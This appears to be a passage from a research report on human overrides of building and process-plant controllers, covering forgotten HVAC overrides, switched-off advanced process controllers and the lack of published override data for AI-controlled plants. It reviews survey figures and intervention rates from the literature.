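Sources on forgotten overrides in buildings give few usable rates. One participant in *Managing Commercial HVAC Systems* called it "extremely common" for operators to leave something in override. Typically, they had overridden a setting to make a repair and then forgotten to release it.

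Katipamula and Fernandez (2020), in *Improving Commercial Building Operations through Building Re-tuning*, studied 151 buildings and listed removing manual overrides as one of 147 possible improvements. In a sample of 69 buildings where improvements were made, the median energy saving was 12 per cent. That figure covers all the improvements together, so it doesn't show how much energy the overrides had wasted.

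The outage that McBeath describes gives a more specific estimate. After the restart cleared the forgotten overrides, the load on the chillers fell by 6 per cent and the four buildings' consumption fell by 8 to 25 per cent, adjusted for outdoor temperature and humidity. The restart presumably also reset other things, and the company that published the figures sells energy optimization, so the figures are better treated as upper estimates.

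In one field test that Granderson and colleagues report, someone overrode a chilled-water valve to a partly open position shortly after 2 p.m. The valve had already been fully open and still couldn't cool the air enough, so the override made things worse. The software diagnosed the problem, and an operator authorized the release at about 9 the next morning, about 19 hours after the override began. Granderson and colleagues recommend monitoring the BACnet priority array for overrides that exceed a time limit and giving staff the final decision on releasing them. They don't report how many overrides the software found across the 44 buildings.

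Across 250 air-supply units at one site, the software reportedly found 30 setpoints outside the site's temperature policy, and it could move them back within limits automatically. Some may have been mistakes and others deliberate choices. A site that uses this feature should also measure the share of operator changes it overwrites, because it is designed to reverse those that fall outside the policy.

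### Advanced control left switched off

Conventional advanced control has a longer record. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, an older article, quotes an average uptime of 86 per cent from a Shell survey and 77 per cent from a study of ethylene plants. It also gives a much bleaker breakdown of what happens to predictive controllers after commissioning:

| Share of applications | Outcome | Support |
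|---|---|---|
| 25% | Fail within months | Not stated |
| 40% | Fail within about three years | Inadequate, with no monitoring |
| 25% | Continue with reduced benefits | Good, but with no monitoring |
| 10% | Deliver increased benefits | Adequate, with online monitoring |

An average uptime of about 80 per cent is hard to reconcile with 65 per cent of applications failing within three years. The uptime surveys may leave out controllers that plants have abandoned, or the surveyed companies may have maintained theirs unusually well. Control Global also reports that plants turn off about 65 per cent of projects in the second and third years if they don't maintain the models regularly. The two 65 per cent figures may come from the same source, so the match is weak confirmation.

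Mipac's *Advanced Process Control failure in Mineral Processing* cites McKinsey for a lower figure, that in some industrial companies fewer than 10 per cent of installed systems are active or properly optimized. Because it covers only some companies, the figure describes bad cases. It also combines systems that are off with systems that are running badly, so it can't be used to estimate how many are off.

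Even an accurate uptime figure doesn't show why a controller is off. At the refinery Boder visited, it would have shown that the optimization scheme was off, but not that operators had tightened its limits. According to an Oil & Gas Journal article, plants mostly use the service factor and operators' comments to decide which controllers need maintenance. The article considers both useful but insufficient, and recommends also documenting the benefits a controller currently delivers, for example by comparing the process with the controller on and off.

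Operators sometimes switch a controller off for reasons other than a fault. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013), a conference abstract, describes operators who return to old habits within several months of the vendor's departure, and incidents after which people unfairly blame the controller. A plant can distinguish these cases from a gradual loss of accuracy by recording when and why operators switch the controller off. According to Oil & Gas Journal, a controller commissioned to maximize production may perform poorly if the goal later changes to minimizing costs, because the controller then runs against different limits.

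### What AI-controlled plants publish

Companies that run closed-loop AI in process plants report savings, quality and running time, but they don't appear to publish override data. PTQ (2025) reports that the type of controller used at Yokkaichi ran a distillation column continuously for more than two years. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) reports that every batch met its specification under a reinforcement-learning controller and that the control room had less work. In discussing the Big West refinery, PTQ (2025) advises building the deepest trust with operations staff, since they can turn the software off, but it doesn't report how often they did.

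Yokogawa's statement that its 35-day trial needed basically no human intervention comes closest to an intervention rate. Yokogawa gives no count or definition of interventions, and the statement covers a trial rather than years of ordinary service. Luo and colleagues report energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent in live experiments on commercial cooling at two facilities. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments of data-centre cooling has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms.

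Robotics researchers routinely publish intervention rates. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) reports the share of steps in the last five attempts at a task that were under human control. *ARMADA* (2025) compares its own system with another over three rounds of evaluation. Its system needed more human help at first, but its intervention rate then fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for the other system.

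These rates are easier to collect in a laboratory, where each attempt is short and the researchers supply the operator. They measure only how long people were in control, so they would not show that an operator's change lasted just two and a half minutes. If a plant's event log records the source of each change, the plant could use it to publish a more informative figure, the share of operator changes that were overwritten.
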